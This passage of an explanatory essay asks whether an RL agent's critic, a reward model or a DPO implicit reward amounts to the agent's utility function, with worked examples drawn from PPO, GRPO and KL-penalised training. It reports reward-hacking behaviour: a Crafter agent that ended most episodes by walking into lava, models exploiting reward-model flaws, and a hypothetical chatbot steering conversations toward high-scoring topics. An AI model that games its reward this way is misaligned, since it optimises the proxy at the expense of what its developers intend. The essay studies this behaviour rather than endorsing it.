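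The first three results suggest that the critic has learned when a resource can be collected, since a diamond can't be collected without an iron pickaxe. For the last result, Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of two scenes from each episode, one 20% and the other 80% of the way through. They also added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe one by one to an early state, and the critic's value estimate generally fell.

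This makes sense as a forecast, because each achievement earns a reward only once, so a full inventory suggests that few rewards remain. If the estimate were a utility, it would imply that the agent prefers not to own a pickaxe. Yet at this stage of training, the agent made both a wood and a stone pickaxe in every evaluation episode. The estimate falls after the agent receives the reward for making the tool, just as V fell to 0 once the chest was open.

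The heuristic sometimes outweighs what the critic has learned about the rules. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, but Naderi and colleagues report that the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone but no pickaxe.

These tests measured only the critic's output, not whether the actor's choices changed in the altered states. The diamond tests also used only moments just before a successful collection. The actor and critic do seem to agree on one behaviour. The agent ended 69.0% of the episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, whereas each point of health lost reduces the reward by 0.1. Just before these exits, the critic's estimate was below zero 71.84% of the time.

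Such a preference could arise from the way advantages are calculated. If a state has an estimated value of −0.2 and entering lava ends the episode with no reward, the advantage of entering it is 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2, so PPO makes that step more likely. Naderi and colleagues used λ = 0.8, which gives the critic's estimates a large effect on the updates. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not show this preference and did better at the two hardest achievements.

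The fit is imperfect, since more than a quarter of the lava exits came from states without a negative estimate. The actor and critic also learned from the same rewards, so their agreement doesn't show that the critic's estimates caused the behaviour.

### How well critics predict their own agents

Many critics predict returns poorly even in familiar situations, unlike most of those discussed above. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined agents that learned to control simulated walking bodies with PPO and a similar method. The critics matched their training targets closely, even on new data, but in one walking task their estimates were off by about 50% from the returns the agents actually collected.

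A critic can fit its training target well and still poorly estimate what the agent will achieve, because the target contains the critic's own earlier estimates. Ilyas and colleagues also found that these inaccurate critics were very useful in training, because agents trained without any baseline got almost ten times less reward. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, traced part of the inaccuracy to critics getting stuck in local optima. They searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for a better one, which improved both the estimates and the agents' returns.

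Q-learning also has an upward bias, because its targets use the highest of several estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so on average it is 0.5 too high, and this excess carries over to the estimate for the preceding state. A PPO critic estimates the return of the current policy without taking a maximum, so it avoids this bias.

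Language models allow a more direct check on critics, because a researcher can stop a model halfway through an answer, have it finish the answer many times, and count how often it succeeds. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this in *VinePPO*, with 256 continuations from each step of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. They counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured success rate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% over training. Many of its errors were large, with hopeless solutions rated as promising and vice versa.

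They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the one most likely to lead the model to a correct answer. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance (20%). When a critic is this inaccurate, its ranking of steps is a poor guide to anything the model might prefer.

Explained variance, the standard measure of a critic's quality, had not revealed a problem. It is the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on it just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the critic outputs 0.9 or 0.1 for the whole of each solution. The variance of the returns is 0.25 and the variance left over is 0.09, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.09/0.25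 = 0.64, even though the critic never distinguishes one step from another. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also cautions that each critic is scored on its own agent's behaviour, so a higher score may mean that the agent has become easier to predict.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average result of nine continuations from each step and left the rest of PPO unchanged. The larger of their two models then reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates, and the smaller one in nine times fewer. Better value estimates do help an actor learn, but here they were averages over the actor's own continuations, not the output of a network.

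### Why a strong model can be a weak critic

Making a critic larger doesn't reliably fix it. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed language model. Errors were similar at every size, and results varied sharply with the random seed. They suspect that some values are too hard to compute in a single pass through a network, so they built a "generative" critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. This critic had lower errors, which fell as it grew.

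The generative critic also ranked possible next steps better than the ordinary critic, though it was still far from reliable. With two candidates, the ordinary critic picked the better one 60.4% of the time and the generative critic 71.1%. With eight candidates, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, the ordinary critic picked the best one 20.4% of the time and the generative critic 33.2%.

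Shan and colleagues also tested GPT-5, a much stronger model, as the critic. Its mean squared error was 0.164. When they told it the size of the model it was assessing and that model's average success rate, the error fell to 0.129. Their trained critic, which had 8 billion parameters and was given the same information, had an error of 0.051. That still corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

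GPT-5 may well have been able to tell whether a line of reasoning was correct. But the value is the probability that a particular weaker model will finish the problem, which depends on that model's habits and gaps. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore have to keep updating the critic as the model learns, whereas they keep a reward model fixed. A critic's output is at least as much a prediction about an agent's competence as a score for what the agent is trying to do.

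### Training without a critic

Given these difficulties, many developers of language models dropped the critic and turned to methods such as GRPO. Its original version divides each answer's lead over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a model reasons correctly for ten steps and then makes a mistake, training discourages all eleven steps equally. *ProCAP* (2026) points out a second limitation, which is that when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, the advantages are all 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. To fix this, it adds a separate signal for each turn of a long task, again without a learned critic.

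If a model trained this way has aims, developers can't find them in a discarded critic. The model might still have learned to estimate value in its own activations, but that is a separate question from whether its training used a critic.

Critics' bad reputation may come partly from the choice of λ. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *Le Critique* that DeepSeek-R1, which popularized critic-free training, came with a comparison of only two settings, 0.95 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end of an 8,192-token answer, a setting of 0.95 gives that reward a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸² in the first token's advantage, so the update for that token depends entirely on the critic's estimates. Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly better results with 0.99989, which keeps about 40% of the weight, than with 1.

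### The case for bringing critics back

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, defended value functions in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He describes a model that takes thousands of steps on a problem and learns nothing until its solution is graded. A value function could indicate after a thousand steps that an approach was failing, so the model could immediately learn to avoid it, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell before the game ends that something went wrong.

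Patel objected that the link between a half-finished solution and its outcome may be too hard to learn, since a programmer can have a wrong idea, turn back and still succeed. Sutskever replied that the objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and he thought value functions would return. But he said that developers could achieve the same things without them, "just more slowly".

Sutskever suggested that human emotions work like a value function. He recalled a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and afterwards took hours to choose his socks. If he is right, the man had lost something he needed for making decisions, even about familiar things. A critic in PPO has a different role, which is to help train the policy. The argument for using better critics in training therefore gives no reason to expect that the finished model will use one when it acts.

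In 2026, researchers returned to critics mainly for long tasks. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that works in a computer terminal. With GRPO, the agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps, and its developers switched to PPO with a full-size critic. *FOCUS* (2026) combines a critic with sampled continuations, which it uses where they should reduce the critic's error most. On an information-search test, it reached 55.4% accuracy, 7.2 points above the best alternative.

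Critics don't always help. In *LightningRL* (2026), which trains a language model that fills in blocks of text in parallel, adding a critic cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 90.3% to 80.7%. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, and found that neither was better in every setting. Critics were worthwhile when computing budgets were small. GRPO caught up when batches were large, but longer and more complex tasks required even larger batches.

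Venkatraman and colleagues improved critics by giving them information that the actor doesn't have. In one of their tasks, a language model fills in a Sudoku one cell at a time. An ordinary critic has to work out much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be solved. Models trained with such a critic did worse than models trained with a group average. Models did best when trained with a critic that was given the solved grid. Giving the critic the solution doesn't distort training at λ = 1, because the solution was fixed before the model chose its move.

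The finished model also can't use this critic, because the critic's estimates depend on a solution that the model never sees. If the model fills in a wrong digit, the critic can compare it with the solution and lower its estimate at once, while the model may still have no information that reveals the error.

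## Can a reward model that is discarded after training be the deployed model's utility?

Once developers switch off a reward model, it fails the use test, like the disconnected ripeness meter on the apple-picking robot. Reversing all its scores would not change the language model's weights, so the model's answers would stay the same.

The reward model's scores might still summarise the deployed model's choices accurately, since they shaped the weights that now produce its answers. The type test is less of an obstacle here than for critics, because the score for a finished answer doesn't forecast later reward. The main question is how well the scores fit the deployed model's choices, which we can calculate exactly for an ideally trained model.

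### What perfect training would produce

Preference training rewards high scores but penalises divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, it aims to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β E[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and r(y) is the reward model's score. Both averages are over the trained model's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

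Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible policy for this objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z, and put that into J. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

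J(π) = β ln Z − β E[ln(π(y)/π*(y))].

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is β times the KL divergence from π*, which is zero only when π equals π*. Any other policy therefore has a lower J.

Suppose the reference model usually gives a vague answer to some question, sometimes a clear one and very rarely an excellent one, and the reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

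| Answer | Score | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 90% | 73.9% | 2.5% |
| Clear | 1 | 9% | 20.1% | 13.8% |
| Excellent | 2 | 1% | 6.1% | 83.7% |

For β = 1, we multiply the reference probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39, which gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 1.219, gives the probabilities in the table.

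So even perfect training can leave a model that gives the worst-scored answer about 74% of the time. Random sampling doesn't cause this, because the model would give that vague answer every time if it always gave its most probable answer.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum in a way that shows why training stops there. At the optimum, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be equal for all answers, since otherwise moving some probability from one answer to another would raise J. At β = 1 it equals 0.198 for all three. The excellent answer scores two points higher than the vague one, but it is already six times as probable as under the reference model, and the penalty for that increase cancels the difference in score.

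The trained model gives answer A more often than answer B only if A's score exceeds B's by more than β times the log of the ratio of B's reference probability to A's. In the example, the trained model's probabilities rank all three answers by score only when β is below about 0.43. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model can give. When answers have tied scores, the reference model still determines how often each is given relative to the others. If a second excellent answer also scored 2 but had a reference probability of one in a million, it would be ten thousand times rarer than the first at every β. *SAGE* (2026) describes this suppression of rare answers as an obstacle to finding new ways of solving problems.

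MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness gives an odd result here. Choosing among the three answers at random would score 1 on average, while the model trained at β = 1 scores 0.32. The best fit therefore has a negative reliability parameter, about −1.3, as if the model were avoiding high scores, even though training raised its average from the reference model's 0.11.

A better candidate is r(y) + β ln π_ref(y). The reward model supplies only the first term, the score, while the second favors answers that were already likely under the reference model. The optimum is exactly the maximum-entropy policy for this sum. At β = 1, the sum is −0.11 for the vague answer, −1.41 for the clear one and −2.61 for the excellent one, which matches the order of the model's probabilities.

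The training objective J is not an expected utility either. A policy that always gives the vague answer has a J of −0.11, and the other two fixed policies have lower values. The optimal mixture has a J of 0.198, which is higher than that of any fixed policy. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a lottery can never be better than its best outcome, so no assignment of utilities to the three answers could rank policies as J does.

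### The score as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum π* as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then normalises. The formula for π* does the same, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. In the example, the prior odds of the excellent answer against the vague one are 1 to 90. At β = 1 the evidence favours the excellent answer by 7.39 to 1, so the odds become about 1 to 12. At β = 0.25 it favours that answer by nearly 3,000 to 1, so the odds become about 33 to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that KL-penalised RL and Bayesian inference have the same solution.

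Korbak and colleagues argue for this reading mainly by considering training without a penalty. The optimal model would then put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several answers if they tie. They say this would be undesirable even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, because people want a language model to produce varied text and express uncertainty. Some methods that bring a model close to a target distribution without maximising a reward also work well. They conclude that closeness to the target explains the success of preference training better than reward maximisation does.

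If the Bayesian account is right, calling the trained model a maximiser of anything may be misleading. But the formula can't settle this, because the same probabilities describe both a Bayesian update on the scores and a noisy maximiser of r(y) + β ln π_ref(y). Someone who thinks that utilities must help produce behaviour would therefore need evidence from inside the model. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in real training, such as the roughly linear growth of reward with the square root of the KL divergence.

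The Bayesian reading is especially clear when a program marks each answer as right or wrong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the original model conditioned on the answer being right. In the paper's small example, the original model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones with 25% each. In the limit, the correct answers get 20%, 44% and 36%. The reward removes the wrong answers but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the correct ones.

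A real network may be unable to represent this target exactly, in which case training produces an imperfect policy. Dymetman compares two such policies. One is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the target's proportions, while the other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. The second policy's reward is 0.05 higher, but its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.78 larger, so it has the higher J when β is below about 0.064. Dymetman suggests that this explains why training on pass/fail rewards often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Such a model may strongly favour one of several equally rewarded answers even though the original model didn't. The frequencies of its answers then reflect how training went, and we shouldn't read them as preferences.

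*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the target distribution itself often concentrates on a few answers when the penalty is weak. According to the paper, the reward, the reference model, and the kind and strength of the penalty jointly define that target, so the reward model alone is not enough to determine it.

Developers don't always follow the formula, either. Dymetman notes that some recent methods drop the KL penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a chosen divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies a method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. If each round reached its optimum, four rounds at β = 1 would have the same result as one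 round at β = 0.25. Two developers could therefore report the same reward model and the same β, yet one's model could usually give the vague answer and the other's the excellent one.

### The reward left in the weights

Although the reward model is gone, a perfectly trained language model still carries information about its scores. The rearranged formula,

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z,

gives the score of an answer in terms of the two models' probabilities. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. At β = 1, the log ratio is −0.20 for the vague answer, 0.80 for the clear one and 1.80 for the excellent one. Each is 0.20 below the original score, and the differences are exactly right.

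Rafailov and colleagues call β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it as if it were a reward model. For each pair of answers that people have compared, DPO adjusts the language model π to give the preferred answer the higher implicit reward. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(m), where m is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the other's and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The loss falls as m grows. Training starts with π equal to the reference model π_ref, so m is initially 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.693.

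The implicit reward is a more promising candidate than the discarded network because it is computed from the trained model, which still exists. Computing it also requires the reference model, which the developer may not have released. Ranking the answers doesn't require β, which only sets the scale.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) emphasise in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that only differences between answers to the same prompt are identifiable. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would leave the optimum unchanged, much as a potential can change a critic's value for a whole state. This may not matter for a chatbot, since it doesn't choose its prompts. But for an agent that can choose its tasks, we would want to know how it ranks whole situations, and the implicit reward can't provide that ranking.

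A more serious problem is that the implicit reward describes only how training changed the model. Suppose the reference model and the trained model both give polite answers 99% of the time and insulting ones 1% of the time. The log ratio is 0 for both kinds of answer. If we read it as a utility, we would conclude that the model is indifferent between politeness and insults, although it is almost always polite. We could include the earlier tendencies by adding β ln π_ref(y), but the sum is β ln π(y), which is just the model's log probability scaled by β.

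The implicit reward also fits too easily. We can take any two language models that give every answer some probability, call one the reference, and compute the log ratio of their probabilities. The other model will be the exact optimum for the resulting reward, even if its training never involved preferences. A utility that rewards exactly the actions an agent takes has the same problem. The implicit reward is informative only if it agrees with something else, such as people's judgements of new answers.

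In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested that agreement. They trained ordinary and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. An ordinary reward model adds a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. When they paraphrased or translated the test answers, the implicit reward models were usually worse than the ordinary ones at picking the preferred answer. On mathematics and code, which were new domains for both kinds, the implicit models did about as well or better.

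The researchers attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on an answer's exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one answer can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. The same information can therefore score differently in different wording, which makes the implicit reward a poor score for outcomes if the outcome we care about is what the user learns.

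A second experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that a language model can rank answers accurately without being able to generate correct ones. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward picked the correct route over an incorrect one in 99.3% of new cases, but the model never produced a correct route when it had to write one itself.

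A model can assign a response a high implicit reward and still almost never write it, because implicit reward measures how much training changed the response's probability relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives a correct route with a probability of one in a billion, training can make that route 20,000 times more likely and its probability will still be only one in 50,000. This failure may reflect the model's ability more than its preferences, since a person can also recognise a good proof without being able to write one. But predictions of the model's answers based on implicit reward would almost always be wrong in such cases.

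DPO may also learn a different implicit reward from the one a separate reward model would learn. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO and training with a separate reward model lead to the same policy if the data are unlimited and both networks can represent the right answer. If only the reward model can represent it, training with the reward model is at least as good as DPO, and the reverse holds if only the language model can.

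Shi and colleagues' analysis favours a separate reward model over DPO when data is limited and only a few features of an answer matter. In a simplified linear setting with n comparisons and d possible features, of which k matter, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k ln d / n, whereas DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the first expression is about 92/n and the second is 10,000/n. Shi and colleagues explain that DPO can turn a simple reward into a complicated one because it has to express the reward through the language model's probabilities.

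### How often do trained models rank answers as people do?

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined fit more directly by checking whether trained models gave a higher probability to the answer that people had preferred in each pair. They tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat and a version of Zephyr trained with DPO.

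The models agreed with people on only 40–42% of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Length explains part of this, because each additional word lowers an answer's probability, while people tend to prefer longer answers. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, agreement rose to 53–54%.

Perfect training would not have produced perfect agreement, as the vague answer shows. At β = 1, the ideal model in the example ranks all three pairs the wrong way round. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated what perfect training would have achieved for each model. If a share α of the raters prefers one answer, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds for it by

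(α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

With 80% of raters in favour and β = 0.1, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. A reference model can favour the other answer by more than that. If its log-probability for the answer raters prefer is lower by 0.1 per token, the odds against that answer after 200 tokens are e²⁰ to 1, or nearly 500 million to 1.

The real models were 19 to 59 percentage points below the median ideal, which Chen and colleagues computed for a range of values of β. That ideal already includes the reference model's influence, so this influence alone can't explain the gap. But the ideal may be too high. When all the raters of a pair agree, the formula gives infinite odds, so the researchers had to substitute a share just below 1, which is still higher than agreement among a few people justifies.

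Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO and tracked the pairs that each one had initially ranked wrongly. In the run they describe in detail, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the loss fell steadily, but fewer than 10% of these pairs had changed to the right order by the time the loss on new data was lowest.

DPO gives the preferred answer the higher implicit reward once the loss for a pair drops below 0.693, but that answer becomes the more probable one only when training also overcomes the reference model's odds against it. If those odds are e²⁰ to 1 and β = 0.1, the loss must fall below −ln σ(2), or 0.127. If they are e⁵⁰ to 1, it must fall below 0.007. When the loss is between 0.693 and the lower threshold for the pair, the implicit reward matches the raters' preference, but the model is still more likely to produce the answer they rejected.

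One can object that the probability of a text is a poor measure of preference. A model might recommend seeing a doctor in a hundred wordings, each with a probability of 0.5%, and recommend waiting in only one, with a probability of 10%. It would then recommend a doctor five times as often as waiting, but comparing one text of each kind would suggest that it prefers waiting. The pairs in a dataset may also contain answers the model would rarely write.

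Chen and colleagues' own results support this objection. They had GPT-4 judge a model's new answers at different stages of DPO. Early on, the answers improved as ranking accuracy rose, but once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the answers got worse. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, but they consider it more relevant than the accuracy of the implicit reward, because people sample answers from the model's probabilities and not from the ratio.

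The study's four models date from 2023 and early 2024, so its figures don't show how well current models fit their reward models. But the reason for separating probability from implicit reward is mathematical and applies whenever training includes a KL penalty.

### Recovering a reward from a model's answers

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It can work from answers that the models actually give, so it avoids the artificial pairs. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a new reward model to the difference between the models' outputs before and after that training.

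The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84% and 88.5%. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to train fresh models. For the smaller size, 12.4% of continuations on one test were toxic before preference training, compared with 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one.

This is encouraging, but the method used information that an outside auditor might not have. The researchers paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the earlier one, so the method didn't have to discover that toxicity was the target. The recovered rewards were also slightly more accurate than the reward model used in training, so they may have captured toxicity in general more than that particular model and its errors.

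Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many rewards fitted equally well. They saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight that performed similarly. Some gave toxic sentences large negative scores, while others mainly gave high scores to harmless ones. The researchers see this variety as useful because it may reflect different human preferences, but someone looking for the model's own utility would have no basis for choosing among the eight.

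A more recent method, from *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a real audit. It uses only samples from a model before and after preference training. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the earlier one, and trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. A perfect network would score each answer by the log of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a constant.

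In the example at β = 0.25, the excellent answer is now 84 times as common as before training, and the vague one is 1/36 as common. The natural logs of these ratios are 4.43 and −3.57. They differ by 8, which is the original lead of 2 divided by β. If training has reached the optimum, the method therefore recovers the scores up to scale and a per-prompt constant.

The researchers knew the original rewards in their experiments, so they could compare the recovered rewards with them. The correlation was at least 0.89. New models trained on the recovered rewards were about as good as the originals, winning between 48% and 52% of direct comparisons. The recovered network is separate from the language model, so researchers can study which features of an answer raise its score. Beigi and colleagues use the network to find flaws that the language model has learned to exploit.

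They provide the strongest evidence here that a discarded reward leaves a recoverable trace in behaviour. But they again recover only the change from the earlier model, which omits tendencies that model already had. They aim for a reward that explains this change, not for the exact original. Their network could pass the fit test as a description of the training, and further experiments could test whether it transfers to new kinds of prompts. However, it fails the use test, as the discarded reward model does.

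### When the scorer stays

Some systems keep a reward model running to choose among drafts, as in best-of-N sampling. If the drafts come from the reference model in the example, the system gives the three answers with these probabilities:

| Drafts | Vague | Clear | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 52.4% | 47.4% |
| 128 | 0.0% | 27.6% | 72.4% |

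The reward model now passes the use test. If an engineer reverses its scores, a system with 16 drafts gives the vague answer almost every time, with no further training. The system also passes the fit test among the answers it has drafted, since it always takes the one with the highest score. It may still miss the best of all possible answers, because the reward model can only choose from what the language model drafts. The policy head of a chess engine limits the search in a similar way. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on dialogue and summaries, the benefit of more drafts levelled off after about 64 to 128.

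A system that keeps its reward model to filter outputs can behave the same way as a trained model deployed without one. Korbak and colleagues point out that filtering a model's outputs and training it with a KL penalty are two ways to approach the same kind of target. Suppose a system samples drafts from the reference model until it accepts one. It accepts each draft with probability exp((r − 2)/β), where 2 is the highest possible score. At β = 1, it always accepts the excellent answer, and accepts the clear one 37% of the time and the vague one 14% of the time. The accepted answers are 73.9% vague, 20.1% clear and 6.1% excellent, the same as in the first table. The system needs about six drafts on average to accept one.

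No test of their answers could distinguish the filtering system from the perfectly trained model, so a strict behaviourist would have to give both the same utility. But an engineer could change the filtering system's choices immediately by editing the reward model, while the trained model would need retraining to get the same effect. At β = 0.25 the filtering system would need about 84 drafts per answer, which gives developers a practical reason to train the model on the scores instead.

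Other systems score an answer before it is complete. They keep several partial solutions, let the language model extend each by a step, and continue with the highest-scoring ones. Razin and colleagues note that developers can adapt reward models to judge intermediate steps, particularly in mathematics. If the score estimates the chance that the model will finish the solution correctly, it is a value estimate and, like any other forecast, fails the type test. Unlike a PPO critic, it still affects the model's answers after training.

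Suppose such a search also uses a reward model to choose among the finished solutions. Replacing the value estimate would change which solutions the system completes, but the system would still choose among them by the reward model's scores. The reward model's score is therefore a better candidate for a utility than the value estimate, just as the result under the rules of chess is a better candidate than the value estimate in AlphaZero.

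This utility belongs to the combined system of language model and reward model. Two companies could use the same language model but choose between its drafts with different reward models, one favouring brevity and the other detail. Given a short draft and a long one, the first company's system would return the short draft and the second's would return the long one. Both systems use the same language model weights, so neither reward model can be the language model's own utility function. In Jiang's definition of alignment, U_A would have to refer to each company's whole system, and a test of the language model alone could give the wrong result for both.

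## Would a learned reward model be a sound utility function if an agent did maximise it?

A system that picks among its own drafts by a reward model's score passes the use test. If an agent chose everything it did to maximise such a score, the score would be the agent's utility function, whatever it ranked highly. But it might be a bad utility function to give an agent. The scores may be meaningless for some of the agent's choices, or they may stop matching what people want once the agent searches hard for high scores.

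### One free constant per prompt

Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, usually with a loss of the same form as DPO's. If y₁ is the preferred answer to a prompt x and y₂ is the rejected one, the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score. Now add to every score a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt. Both scores in the bracket rise by c(x), so their difference and the loss stay the same. No amount of data of this kind can determine c(x).

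Suppose a reward model scores a careful answer to a medical question at 1 and a careless answer at −1, and scores a good poem at 6 and a bad poem at 4. The scores in each pair differ by 2, so each pair has a loss of 0.127. An agent that could choose which request to work on would rather write the bad poem than give the careful medical answer. If we add 10 to both medical scores, the losses don't change, but the agent now prefers the careless medical answer, at 9, to the good poem, at 6.

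The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets us add one constant to a whole utility function, but a reward model has a separate free constant for every prompt. The trained network still outputs definite numbers, but how its scores compare between prompts depends on its starting weights and how it generalises, because labellers never compared responses to different prompts. This can matter even for a chatbot that doesn't choose its prompts, if it can influence what people ask next, for example by steering a conversation towards high-scoring topics.

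Researchers who compare reward models have to correct for such constants, because raw scores can differ widely between models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the same prompt and the same one-word answers, and the average score was about −30 in one model and +17 in another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's scores so that answers from the initial policy averaged 0. This removes one constant per model but leaves the offsets between prompts. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured every gain from the average score for the same prompt, which also removes c(x).

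Even within one prompt, differences in a reward model's score reflect how consistently labellers agree, not differences in utility like the traveller's, which came from choices between lotteries. Suppose 99% of labellers prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and 60% prefer the answer that recommends the safer of two treatments. The fitted differences are ln 99 (about 4.6) and ln 1.5 (about 0.4). If these differences are additive, an agent that maximised the score would recommend the less safe treatment whenever that avoided a spelling mistake.

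### What reward models score highly

Christian, Kirk and colleagues got their numbers by having each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are words, word fragments and symbols, and each vocabulary held about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. One, built on Google's Gemma, put words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" at the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other, built on Meta's Llama, ranked "freedom" above "love" and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to mark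 down the words themselves.

The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. This is reasonable if the scores rate words as answers, because a code fragment is a bad reply to either question, but it would be strange if they rated the things the words name. An agent that maximised these scores would produce the word "freedom" and have no reason to make anyone freer.

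Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten models for "worst", but in only two for "best". How common a word is should have little to do with whether people prefer it as an answer, so the researchers suspected that the effect came from the language models the reward models were built on.

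Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up that suspicion in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as success and ability, or with "communion", such as love and friendship. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something bad, such as the worst. On the positive versions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On the negative versions, the pattern reversed. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same split in their word probabilities before any preference training.

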